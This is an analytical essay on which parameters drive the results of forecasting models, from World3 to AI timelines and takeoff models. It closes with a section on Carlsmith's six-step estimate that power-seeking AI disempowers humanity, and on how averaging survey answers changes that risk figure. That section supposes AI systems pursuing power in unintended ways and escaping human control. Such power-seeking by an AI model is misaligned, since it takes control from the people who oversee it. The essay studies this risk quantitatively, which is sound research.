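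The test covers only two changes at a time, at the sizes the analyst chose. The critic's reversal of Davidson's lesson involved three changes, and separating their effects would take eight runs. Swart (1985), in *Sensitivity of an Ecological System Dynamics Model to Combination Parameter Changes*, used J. W. Hearne's method to look for the combination of changes to which a model is most sensitive, and compared its effect with that of single changes of the same overall size. For small changes to a smooth model, that combination moves each parameter in proportion to its elasticity. If 33 parameters have equal elasticities, the combination has √33, or about 5.7, times the effect of putting the whole change into one of them. So a model can pass every one-at-a-time test and still respond strongly to many small errors that shift its output in the same direction.

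### World3 and the collapse that three parameters prevented

A famous dispute over small combined changes concerned World3, the computer model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built it for the Club of Rome. The model links population, farming, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources. *Computation and the Human Predicament* (American Scientist, 2012) counts about 150 equations and more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values. In the "standard run", which continues the trends of the time, industry and population collapse in the twenty-first century.

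Vermeulen and De Jongh (1976), in *Parameter sensitivity of the Limits to Growth world model*, first changed parameters one at a time to find the most sensitive ones, then changed those in combination. Changing three parameters by 10 percent each in 1975 was enough to avert the collapse. Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros (2019), in *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model*, list the parameters in these combinations: the capital needed to produce a unit of industrial output, the share of that output that people consume, and the lifetime of industrial capital.

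A rough calculation suggests why such small changes can have such large effects. Suppose a dollar of yearly output needs three dollars of capital, capital lasts 14 years, people consume 43 percent of output, and 35 percent is left for investment. Capital then grows by 0.35/3 − 1/14, or 4.5 percent a year. If the first three of these numbers each move by 10 percent in the direction that slows industry, investment falls to 30.7 percent of output and growth falls to 0.307/3.3 − 1/12.6, or 1.4 percent a year. Over fifty years, capital doubles instead of growing ninefold.

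Growth is the small difference between two larger numbers, investment and depreciation, so modest changes to each can remove most of it. Compounding then magnifies the effect over time. Interaction plays a smaller part, because the combined effect of the three changes on the growth rate is close to the sum of their separate effects.

Austin and Cottler also used results like these against the model, arguing in 1977 that the output of a model so sensitive to its inputs is "of little practical interest".

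*The Limits to Growth* had already given a general answer to such criticism in 1972. *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) quotes the book as being interested "only in the broad behavior modes" of the system. The book described its graphs as indications of the system's tendencies, not exact predictions for any year. In one of the team's own sensitivity tests, large errors in how much capital it takes to extract resources hardly changed the date at which resource costs began to climb.

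This answer rebuts complaints about exact dates and numbers, but not Vermeulen and De Jongh's criticism, because a future without a collapse is a different behaviour mode. The authors' resource test doesn't help either. Its result held as long as resource use kept growing at about 4 percent a year, and slower industrial growth would undermine that condition. According to American Scientist, the book also made blunt statements about the future despite its disclaimers, and its authors offered the model as a guide to policy.

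They could have defended the book better by pointing out that it argued early changes in behaviour, policy and technology could prevent the collapse. One of its few successful scenarios held investment down to the level of depreciation, and in the round-number example, the three 10 percent changes close more than two thirds of the gap between the two. On this reading, Vermeulen and De Jongh had found a policy that works and is easier than the book suggested. Their result is a way to escape the forecast if people can choose those three parameters, but an error in the forecast if people can only estimate them. *Sensitivity Analysis in System Dynamics* (Tank-Nielsen, 1976) made a related point, treating who judges a model's sensitivity, and how, as a central question.

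Heath and colleagues later ran World3 a million times with parameters drawn independently. The standard deviation was 15 to 20 percent for parameters based on intuition or a single source, and smaller for better-supported ones. The outputs varied widely in size, with the standard deviation of world population reaching about 1.5 billion, compared with a peak of about 7 billion in the standard run. But more than 95 percent of runs had nearly the same shape, and few avoided a collapse.

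The two studies are compatible. If three independent parameters each have a standard deviation of 10 percent, the chance that all of them are off by at least that much in the required directions is about 0.4 percent. Heath and colleagues assumed the parameters were independent, and the chance would be higher if they were correlated. They also kept each parameter constant throughout a run, whereas Vermeulen and De Jongh changed theirs in the simulated year 1975.

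The stable shape may come more from the model's equations than from the evidence. World3 has no explicit sector for renewable resources, so its economy depends on a stock of resources that can only shrink. Heath and colleagues consider a collapse nearly guaranteed for that reason. Sampling the existing parameters could not have tested the effect of this omission.

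## What drives the results of the main AI takeoff and timelines models?

A few parameters cause most of the spread in the results of each AI forecasting model. But sampling tests only the equations and ranges that a modeller has written down, which limits what it can show about these models, as it did for World3. New data and rewritten equations have moved some forecasts by five years or more, and sampling within the original models could not have revealed most of those shifts.

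### The Full Takeoff Model

With Davidson's 2023 best guesses, the model reached full automation in about 2040. Astral Codex Ten gave the model's main result as a takeoff of roughly three years. Epoch AI published a 10,000-run Monte Carlo analysis, a brief report on parameter importance, and a second Monte Carlo analysis with more aggressive assumptions about how much computing power full automation requires. Comparing the two Monte Carlo analyses shows how much the results depend on the disputed distribution for this requirement. One reviewer of Davidson's draft thought the effective FLOP gap was probably the most important input.

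In a more revealing test in the draft *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson ran five scenarios twice, the second time without letting AI automation speed up progress. The table gives the number of years from 20 percent to full automation of the economy.

| Scenario | With AI automation | Without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines, best guess | 3.7 | 16.5 | 4.5 |
| Medium timelines, best guess | 5.0 | 14.0 | 2.8 |
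| Long timelines, best guess | 15.7 | 63.6 | 4.1 |
| Medium timelines, aggressive | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Medium timelines, conservative | 27.0 | 46.5 | 1.7 |

Davidson estimates that the feedback loop makes takeoff about 2.5 times faster overall. The choice of inputs matters much more, since takeoff takes almost 70 times as long with the conservative inputs as with the aggressive ones. This comparison somewhat understates the loop's relative importance, because each set of inputs shifts many parameters in the same direction.

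Removing the loop also reverses the order of the scenarios, making takeoff slower on short timelines than on medium ones. This is probably because capable AI needs little training in the short-timelines scenario, so developers can train it before they have enough chips to run it across the whole economy. The order doesn't reverse when takeoff covers only research tasks, which far fewer people do.

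A formula in the draft shows when the loop starts to matter. If AI does a share f of research tasks, then

growth of research inputs = (1 − f) × growth of human inputs + f × growth of effective compute

Davidson expected human inputs to software research to grow by about 25 percent a year once investors noticed AI's potential, and effective compute to grow by about 100 percent. AI's contribution overtakes that 25 percent when f reaches about 0.25. Until then, spending drives the model. Davidson thought bottlenecks would raise the threshold to perhaps 0.35.

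Some inputs hardly affect the results even when they are badly wrong. Davidson acknowledges that the model has 10 to 100 times too many software and hardware researchers, but says this makes little difference because training requirements nearly always limit automation more than the number of AIs companies can run does. The exception is when those requirements are low, which for hardware research means below roughly 10³¹ operations. Davidson later cut his median requirement to 10³¹, so the headcounts are worth checking again when using the lower figure.

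Another reviewer found that a larger penalty for doing research in parallel delayed full automation by five years. The reviewer had lowered the exponent λ, which is 1 if researchers never duplicate each other's work, from 0.7 to 0.1. The delay was only about two years with the aggressive settings, so the penalty interacts with the other parameters. But the test probably exaggerates its effect. Davidson estimates the returns to research, r, from past data:

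past growth of technology / past growth of research inputs = λ × r

If λ is lower, r must be higher to explain the same history. When research inputs keep growing steadily, the two changes cancel exactly, so the forecast stays the same. A lower λ therefore changes the forecast only when inputs speed up, because technology then responds more slowly. The reviewer changed λ without changing r, which contradicts the data Davidson used to set r.

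New data shortened the model's forecast much more than this penalty lengthened it. In 2025 an outside researcher updated the model's growth rate for effective compute from 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year. The researcher also guessed that the AI systems of 2024 could do about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, which implied that full automation needed about 2 × 10³² operations instead of 10³⁶. The table shows the year of full automation.

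| | Original growth in effective compute | Updated growth |
|---|---|---|
| Original requirement | 2040 | Late 2034 |
| Updated requirement | 2032 | Late 2028 |

The changes shorten the timeline by about five and eight years when made separately, but by only about 11 years when made together. Lowering the requirement makes less difference when effective compute is growing quickly, because developers would have reached the higher requirement sooner anyway. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that updated versions give medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

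The growth rate is the better supported of these two updates because it is based on measured trends. The 2.5 percent figure is a guess. The result also depends on the gap between 1 percent and 100 percent automation, which the researcher kept at Davidson's six orders of magnitude.

### The AI Futures Model

The Automated Coder date in the December 2025 version depends most on three parameters: how superexponential the growth in time horizon is, how quickly the horizon currently doubles, and what horizon an Automated Coder needs. Kwa found that varying the first can move the date from 2028 to 2049.

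The forecasters' revisions show how much the other two matter. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland cut his median for the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5, and his forecast for the Automated Coder moved up by a year and a half, from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo cut the doubling time to 4 months and the required horizon from three years to one, and his forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. New measurements and other evidence also contributed to both shifts, so neither isolates the effect of a single input.

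The parameters also interact. Replacing the superexponential trend with an exponential one delayed Kokotajlo's Automated Coder date from 2029 to 2034, but with a doubling time of about 4 months, the exponential trend gives 2030. A one-at-a-time test of the trend's shape would have shown a five-year effect at the earlier doubling time and a much smaller one at 4 months.

Takeoff depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves. The model scores research taste in standard deviations of human ability. One parameter, the slope, sets how many standard deviations AI gains from a given increase in effective compute. Another, the multiplier, sets how much more a top researcher gets out of each experiment than a median one. If m is the number of times research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, then

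m is proportional to slope × log(multiplier)

Research taste alone can keep accelerating progress if m is greater than β from the Jones equation. Both the slope and the multiplier affect m, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. Later in 2026, Lifland raised the slope from 2.1 to 2.3 and the multiplier from 3.7 to 4, which raised m by about 16 percent. Kokotajlo uses the same multiplier but a slope of 3, which makes his m 30 percent higher than Lifland's. With Lifland's December medians, each doubling of AI's research speed-up would take 20 percent longer than the last if only taste improved, so the median case was not far below the threshold.

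Several other parameters can lengthen takeoff to more than six and a half years, including the effect of a tenfold cut in computing power for experiments and the growth rate of software efficiency in 2024. Another is how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labour, which matters mostly because its 90 percent interval is so wide, from 2 to 201 times.

These findings don't show how much of the variance comes from each parameter or from interactions. They also don't cover what the model leaves out, which the forecasters adjust for by hand. In December 2025, Lifland moved the median date of the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. He raised the probability that superintelligence would follow within three years from 43 to 60 percent, mainly because AI could also automate chip design, chip production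 and the rest of the economy. Adjusting for omissions moved his date by about as much as the later change in doubling time did.

### METR's eight-parameter model

Kwa's model for METR has two equations:

S′ = [L / (1 − f)]^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × [log(C × S) − log E])

S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and computing power. Dividing L by 1 − f represents people moving to the tasks AI can't do. If AI does half of all the research tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. In the second equation, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises after that. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) gives an S-shaped curve that approaches 100 percent without reaching it.

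The second equation shows why automation slowness, 1/v, matters so much. Going from 50 to 99 percent automation requires effective compute to grow by a factor of e^(4.6/v), which is about 1,000 at the low end of Kwa's range for slowness and about 240 million at the high end. At the growth rate of early 2026, with software improving 5-fold a year and computing power growing 2.6-fold, those increases would take 2.7 and 7.5 years. Kwa's range for the share of tasks that AI could already do in January 2026, 25 to 50 percent, makes a difference of only a little over a year at a middling value of slowness.

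In Kwa's sweeps, described earlier, automation slowness and β had the largest effects, and he concluded that dates after 2036 would need high values of both. Varying one parameter at a time can't show what happens when both are high, but the equations make this easy to check. The table gives rough dates for 99 percent automation, with every parameter except these two in the middle of its range.

| | β = 0.65 | β = 0.9 |
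|---|---|---|
| Slowness of 2.85 | Early 2033 | Late 2034 |
| Slowness of 3.8 | Mid-2036 | Early 2039 |

Raising slowness and β separately produces delays that add up to a little over five years, and raising them together produces a delay of about six, so most of the combined delay is additive. Moderately high values of both, such as a slowness of 3.3 and a β of 0.8, move the median to early 2036, although neither value would do so alone. If both distributions peak in the middle, the chance that both parameters are at least that high is nearly 4 percent. The chance that slowness is above 3.6, where it moves the median to 2036 without a high β, is about 10 percent. A slow rise in automation is therefore the more likely reason for a late date in this model, and a high β makes the date later.

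Kwa also didn't vary the present growth rate of software efficiency or the projections for computing power and staff, so the sweeps don't show how much these inputs matter. Leaving out the growth rate is odd, because he names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two key uncertainties. But the same rough calculation suggests that the starting rate hardly matters. If software efficiency is growing 3-fold a year instead of 5-fold, 99 percent automation comes only about five months later, because growth soon moves towards the rate that labour and computing power can support.

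In Kwa's projection, computing power doubles yearly around 2030, and its growth then slows gradually. If it instead grew by 60 percent a year from 2029, 99 percent automation would come a little over a year later than projected. That delay is nearly as large as the effect of raising β to 0.9, but computing power isn't among the top parameters because the analysis never varied it.

### GATE

With its default settings, GATE forecasts that gross world product will grow by 23 percent in 2027, even though *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says that GATE doesn't reach artificial general intelligence until 2034 with its median parameters. Growth comes early because the simulated investors foresee the gains from automation and spend heavily to get them.

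Epoch AI offers optional additions to its model that lower the forecast. One makes investors unsure how AI will turn out, and another makes it harder for workers to move out of automated tasks. Each changes the equations, so switching it on tests the model's structure as well as its inputs. Sampling from the default version would not show the effect of investor uncertainty.

GATE's numerical instability makes a full variance-based analysis harder. Suppose the model has 20 uncertain parameters and the solver fails on 2 percent of runs at random. The two-table method needs 22 runs for each row, so an analyst who dropped every row with a failure would lose about 36 percent of the runs. It would be worse if the failures clustered where growth is fastest, because dropping those rows would remove the most extreme forecasts and make the parameters behind them look less important.

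GATE's strength is the link from economic growth back to AI investment, which neither the AI Futures Model nor Kwa's model includes. It is much less useful for the period after AI automates all research. The AI Futures Project notes that neither GATE nor the Full Takeoff Model claims to describe that period well.

### Equations against parameter values

The change from the *AI 2027* timelines model to the AI Futures Model shows how much a model's equations can affect its forecast. With every parameter at its median, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the difference as follows.

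| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of time horizon | 1 year |
| Less acceleration from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Adding computing power for experiments as an input to research | 1 year |

Only the first row reflects new parameter estimates, and about 0.6 years of it came from time horizons growing more slowly than the forecasters had expected. The third row reflects new input data. The other two rows, which total about three years, come from changes in how the model works.

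The two-year delay has two causes. The old model assumed, without the forecasters noticing, that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever, without improvements getting harder to find. It also overestimated the speed-up from AI in the years before the superhuman coder. A bug caused about half of that excess, and the rest came from interpolating too optimistically between two estimates.

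Varying every parameter of the old model would not have revealed the missing diminishing returns, because the model had no parameter for them. The forecasters had, in effect, unknowingly fixed that parameter at zero. Comparing the model with an equation from growth economics would have been more useful here than running it another 10,000 times.

The division into years is approximate. If the changes interact, the size of each depends on the order in which the forecasters made them, as with the Shapley effects described earlier. The division also depends on the starting point. With exponential growth in time horizons, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in September 2028, which makes the total difference 3.25 years instead of five.

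Kwa's simplified model gives similar dates to the AI Futures Model with about a quarter of the parameters, which suggests that the dates are robust to the changes he tried. One of these changes, removing the limit on how far computing power can make up for scarce labour, did push towards earlier dates. He thinks this makes little difference because the ratio of computing power to labour changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period. However, the *AI 2027* model shows that other changes can matter a great deal.

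### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

Kokotajlo was already uneasy about relying on time horizons in December 2025. He didn't know whether an Automated Coder needed a horizon of one month or 100 years. Those horizons are about ten doublings apart, or more than three years at 4 months per doubling. For uplift, even the wide range of 10 to 40 used earlier covers only about two doublings of (uplift − 1), or less than a year at 5 months per doubling. The shape of the trend also matters less for uplift, because (uplift − 1) grows closer to exponentially than time horizons do.

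In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project added uplift and revenue as alternatives to time horizon. Each method, or anchor, sets the effective compute that the Automated Coder requires, and the rest of the model calculates when the leading company will reach that level. Each forecaster weights the three anchors, and the overall forecast is the weighted mixture of the three resulting distributions. Uplift gets the most weight.

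The revenue anchor assumes that revenue grows exponentially with a score that combines many AI benchmarks. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points. The forecasters then guess how much revenue the leading company would have when it first builds an Automated Coder, and this guess is the weak part of the method. A simpler calculation from December 2025 shows how the revenue target and the growth rate affect the date. The leading companies earned about $20 billion a year, and if that grew 4.1-fold a year, it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. Lowering the target to $10 trillion brings the date forward by 1.6 years, while raising growth to 8-fold a year instead brings it forward by about two.

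That growth rate has now been observed. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. Growth sped up partly because Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year compared with OpenAI's three- to fourfold, became a larger share of the total. The AI Futures forecasters expect Anthropic's growth to slow and use medians of five- to sevenfold growth.

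Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors gave him nearly the same date. He had chosen the parameters for each by judgement, without working out the results beforehand. A fourth method, comparing real events with the *AI 2027* scenario, gave mid-2027 if progress continued at about 75 percent of the scenario's pace, or early 2028 at 60 percent. The agreement made him slightly more confident.

Slightly is about right, because the methods have a lot in common. The same person chose all the parameters. The three anchors feed the same model, so they share its projections of computing power and its equations for how AI speeds up research. Even the data overlap, since Anthropic's models affect the time-horizon trend, the surveys of uplift and much of the growth in revenue. If three equally uncertain estimates have a correlation of ρ between each pair, they are worth

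3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent estimates. With ρ = 0.7, that is only 1.25. The forecasters also acknowledge that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before setting his uplift parameters.

Mixing the three distributions is sensible because it keeps roughly the width of each one when they agree, whereas averaging three independent estimates would narrow the forecast. Agreement is still a useful test of the time-horizon method. The forecasters would have had good reason to doubt that method if the estimates from uplift and revenue had been around 2040.

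Their dates moved slightly earlier in the mid-2026 update. A third forecaster on the team used the model to get a 70 percent probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030, then lowered it to 60 percent to allow for unknown problems. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

### Detailed models and simple ones

The AI Futures Project argues that a detailed model lets readers see which trends and arguments matter to its forecasts, replace guesses they disagree with, and update the model when new data arrive. Combining many considerations without a model is hard, and the project's best guess is that extrapolating trends has worked better than intuition alone.

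Users can also answer more questions with a more detailed model. Kwa's model covers only dates. Davidson and Houlden's model of a software explosion keeps computing power constant, while the AI Futures Model lets it grow during takeoff. The mid-2026 version of the AI Futures Model also simulates the training of the leading company's AI, so users can study policies that restrict computing power. Adding this simulation made the modeled takeoff somewhat slower.

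Kwa also points out that a model with fewer parameters is less able to overfit a few data points. The hidden assumption about diminishing returns in the *AI 2027* model supports his worry about mistaken assumptions. But that model was simpler than its successor, which shows that assumptions can be hard to notice in a small model, where they may be left out, as well as in a large one.

The strongest evidence for simple models is that the AI Futures Project's three-parameter uplift formula gives dates for the Automated Coder similar to those from its own full model. The two aren't independent, since the same people chose the inputs, but the agreement shows that most of the full model's components have little effect on this date. Someone who only wants the date can use the formula and immediately see how the date changes with each parameter.

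Neither kind of model has passed a proper test against historical data. Kwa wanted to test his on data from before 2026 but thought this probably wasn't feasible, because the model's main effect is AI automating AI research, and AI did little of that work before 2025. Older forecasts are some help. Decades ago, Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg predicted human-level AI by extrapolating computing power, and the AI Futures Project considers their record surprisingly good. But that record supports extrapolating computing power more than it supports any particular feedback equation.

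It seems best to use a small model for dates and a detailed one for takeoff, and to investigate when their predictions conflict. Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people slow it down. Those exceptions matter a lot, but neither kind of model estimates how likely they are.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

By late 2026, forecasters could compare some of these assumptions with measurements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined internal evidence at the company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes eleven weeks of work covering benchmark results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys.

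Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that the figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

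The spread from 1.1 to 2.9 shows how sensitive the result is to choices in the analysis. It is wider than the statistical interval, so collecting more scores of the same kind would not resolve it.

METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80 percent of the extra 0.9, then progress would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI, and AI multiplies that pace by about 1.6.

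This is hard to reconcile with Kwa's model, in which AI multiplies software progress by [1/(1 − f)]^α. For a factor of 1.6, AI would have to do about 90 percent of research tasks with a mid-range α, or about 74 percent with the highest. Kwa put the share at 25 to 50 percent in January 2026, and with mid-range parameters his model reaches only a little over half by October. The lower estimate of 1.4 fits better, since it requires about 71 percent with a mid-range α or 52 percent with the highest. The comparison is rough because the benchmark index also reflects growth in computing power, but it suggests that labour matters more than Kwa assumed, that automation is further along, or that the index overstates the acceleration at Anthropic.

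The evidence on β is weaker. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) lists among METR's central conclusions that it saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. According to Lorica, this conclusion covers the next year. It makes a very high β somewhat less likely, but it can't show how hard improvements will be to find after several more years of faster progress.

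Coding uplift remains difficult to measure, although the AI Futures Project now gives it the most weight. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes new data suggesting that recent models speed developers up, but randomised trials have become a less reliable way to measure this. One developer told METR (2026) that they avoided submitting tasks that would take them 20 hours alone but that AI could finish in two, because the trial might forbid them to use AI. The trial therefore missed some of the tasks where AI helped most. Surveys have other problems. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and thought the staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, citing its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

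Research taste has even less public evidence behind it. Lifland raised his estimate of the slope because of preliminary results from one research group, but the group had not published them by the mid-2026 update. Much of the evidence on acceleration is also unavailable to other forecasters. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying the redacted material could help other developers move faster.

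The newest forecasts depend on whether progress keeps accelerating. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Three years at twice the old pace would bring six years' worth of progress, or about 20 years' worth if the pace kept doubling every year from there. A single estimate of the present pace can't distinguish these cases, so the most useful next measurement would be the same index at Anthropic a year later.

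## What drives estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe?

Many estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe come from multiplying the probabilities of several steps that must all happen. The arithmetic is far simpler than in a takeoff model, but the result still depends heavily on how uncertain each probability is, whether those uncertainties are correlated, and which kind of average the analyst reports.

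### Carlsmith's six steps

The main example is Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at Open Philanthropy. It estimates the probability that by 2070 AI systems permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and that this is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science or military strategy, and make plans using a realistic picture of what power would let them do. In the table, each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and the last column gives the overall probability if that step were certain and the others stayed the same.

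| Step | Probability | Overall result if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
| Systems that don't seek power are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 12.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
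| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 12.8% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5 percent. All six have the same elasticity, because raising any one of them by 1 percent raises the product by 1 percent. But they differ in how far they can move, and the last has almost no room to rise but could fall a long way. A group of superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, put it at 40 percent, which by itself would cut Carlsmith's result to 2.2 percent.

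In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10 percent without saying which steps had changed. Greater confidence in the first step, that such AI is coming, can't explain the whole increase, since even certainty about it would raise the estimate to only 7.9 percent. Raising either the third or the fifth step from 40 percent to about 78 percent could explain it. So could raising each of the first five steps by about a seventh, which would take the third from 40 percent to only 46 percent. People debating one step at a time might not bother to argue about a change that small.

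Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the steps and got results from about 1 to 40 percent. His central estimate also varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations were salient. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, put in his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3 percent, which he later adjusted to about 4, according to the Alignment Newsletter.

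The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1 percent. Their estimates for the last three steps were 25, 5 and 40 percent, which multiply to 0.5 percent, so their overall estimate would be too high even if the first three steps were certain. This is probably because each figure summarises many people's answers, and multiplying the typical answers for each step doesn't necessarily give the typical overall answer.

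### What uncertainty does to a product

Suppose a catastrophe takes two steps, and an analyst thinks the probability of each is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9.

| First step | Second step | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

If the two probabilities are independent, the four rows are equally likely. The product then has a mean of 0.25 and a median of 0.09. It is skewed because it is high only when both probabilities are high.

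If the two probabilities always move together, only the first and last rows can occur, and the mean rises to 0.41. In general,

mean of the product = product of the means + covariance

The covariance is 0 in the independent case and 0.16 when the probabilities move together.

Conditional probabilities are supposed to account for this. If the two probabilities always match, the first step happening is evidence that both are 0.9. The probability of the second step, given the first, is then 0.82 rather than 0.5. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.82 gives the right answer, 0.41. But Carlsmith warns that people may find it hard to imagine updating on the earlier premises, and so treat the steps as less correlated than they are. For example, someone who has underestimated how hard it is to control an AI's goals may have set the third, fourth and fifth steps all too low. An analyst who samples the probabilities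 can use the methods for correlated parameters described earlier, but needs an estimate of the correlation.

### The "dissolving" argument

In 2022, Bates argued in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that people worried about AI had overestimated the risk because they overlooked this skew. The data came from a survey of 42 readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's steps with two main differences. They assumed that advanced AI gets built, and they separated out-of-control AI from AI that somebody deliberately uses to cause extinction.

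Bates then created 5,000 synthetic forecasts, each by picking one respondent's answer at random for each of the six questions and multiplying the answers. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used the same method in 2018 to argue that an apparently empty universe is not a paradox, even though the average estimate of the number of alien civilisations is high.

About half of the synthetic forecasts put the risk below 3 percent, while about 5 percent of them put it at 50 percent or more. Multiplying a typical answer to each question would have given 18.7 percent. Bates's headline figure, 1.6 percent, is the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, the analyst converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies all N odds together, takes the Nth root and converts the result back to a probability. Forecasts very close to zero greatly lower this average.

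When Bates used only the self-described experts, the share of forecasts below 3 percent fell from about half to between 35 and 40 percent. Using adjusted estimates from Carlsmith and ten reviewers lowered it to the same range. Merging some of the model's steps to leave four removed the most extreme low forecasts but hardly changed the main result. Replacing the survey answers with Carlsmith's numbers, varied by at most 1 percent, gave almost the same result as multiplying those numbers directly, which confirms that the skew comes from the wide disagreement among respondents.

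In the most informative test, which a reader later suggested, Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, and the headline estimate rose from 1.6 percent to about 7 percent. A tenth of 42 people is about four, so the estimate depends heavily on the four or so lowest answers to each question.

Bates also compared the synthetic forecasts below 3 percent with those above 35 percent, which is a form of Monte Carlo filtering. Whether a power-seeking AI would succeed in disempowering humanity separated the low forecasts from the high ones better than any other question about out-of-control AI. The same question explained nearly all the difference between experts and other respondents. The experts put the probability that people would fail to stop such an AI at about three in four, while the others put it at about one in two.

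### Mean or median?

Several readers objected that expected harm depends on the mean. In the simulation, 7.6 percent of the synthetic forecasts put the risk above 35 percent. If each forecast is equally likely to be right, these alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35 = 2.7 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, which is more than the headline figure for all the forecasts. The mean of the synthetic forecasts was about 9.7 percent.

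This objection is correct. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a second coin lands heads 99 percent of the time or 1 percent of the time. The fair betting odds on heads are even, whatever the median or geometric mean of the two cases. The geometric mean of odds has a good record for combining several people's forecasts of the same event, but that record is weak evidence that it works here, because a synthetic forecast combines answers from six different people and isn't anyone's considered view of the whole question.

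Bates replied that the preference for the geometric mean was weak and that the distribution was the main point. A government would act differently in a low-risk world and a high-risk one, so any single average can mislead. This is a fair point only if the government can find out which world it is in before it has to act.

### Do the same people give low answers throughout?

Another objection was that mixing answers from different respondents removes the correlation among each respondent's own answers. Suppose one expert gives 20 percent for each of six steps and another gives 90 percent. Their overall estimates are 0.006 percent and 53 percent, with a mean of 27 percent. If the probability for each step is drawn at random from either expert, the mean falls to 2.8 percent, because most synthetic forecasts contain a few of the first expert's low answers.

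Bates checked how much this mattered by multiplying each respondent's own answers.

| | Geometric mean of odds | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed across respondents | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| Each respondent's own answers | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Keeping each person's answers together nearly doubles the mean, although missing answers in the survey may account for part of the gap. The choice of average has a much larger effect, changing the result by a factor of six or seven in either row. Keeping the answers together and using the mean gives 17.3 percent, close to the 18.7 percent that Bates set out to correct.

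Whether to keep the correlation depends on its cause. If some respondents give high answers to everything because they are pessimistic, mixing removes part of that bias. But if they give high answers because they believe AI's goals will be hard to control, mixing removes a real connection between the steps, since that difficulty would make several of them more likely.

### More than one route to catastrophe

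Multiplying the premises' probabilities covers only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith acknowledges that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of the six premises are false, so the product is a lower bound. He suggests adding a percentage point or two to account for this.

The number of steps can also bias the result. People hesitate to give any claim a very high probability, so every extra step tends to lower the product. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again gives about 5 percent. The agreement is only weak evidence against such a bias, because Carlsmith was already used to thinking in six steps.

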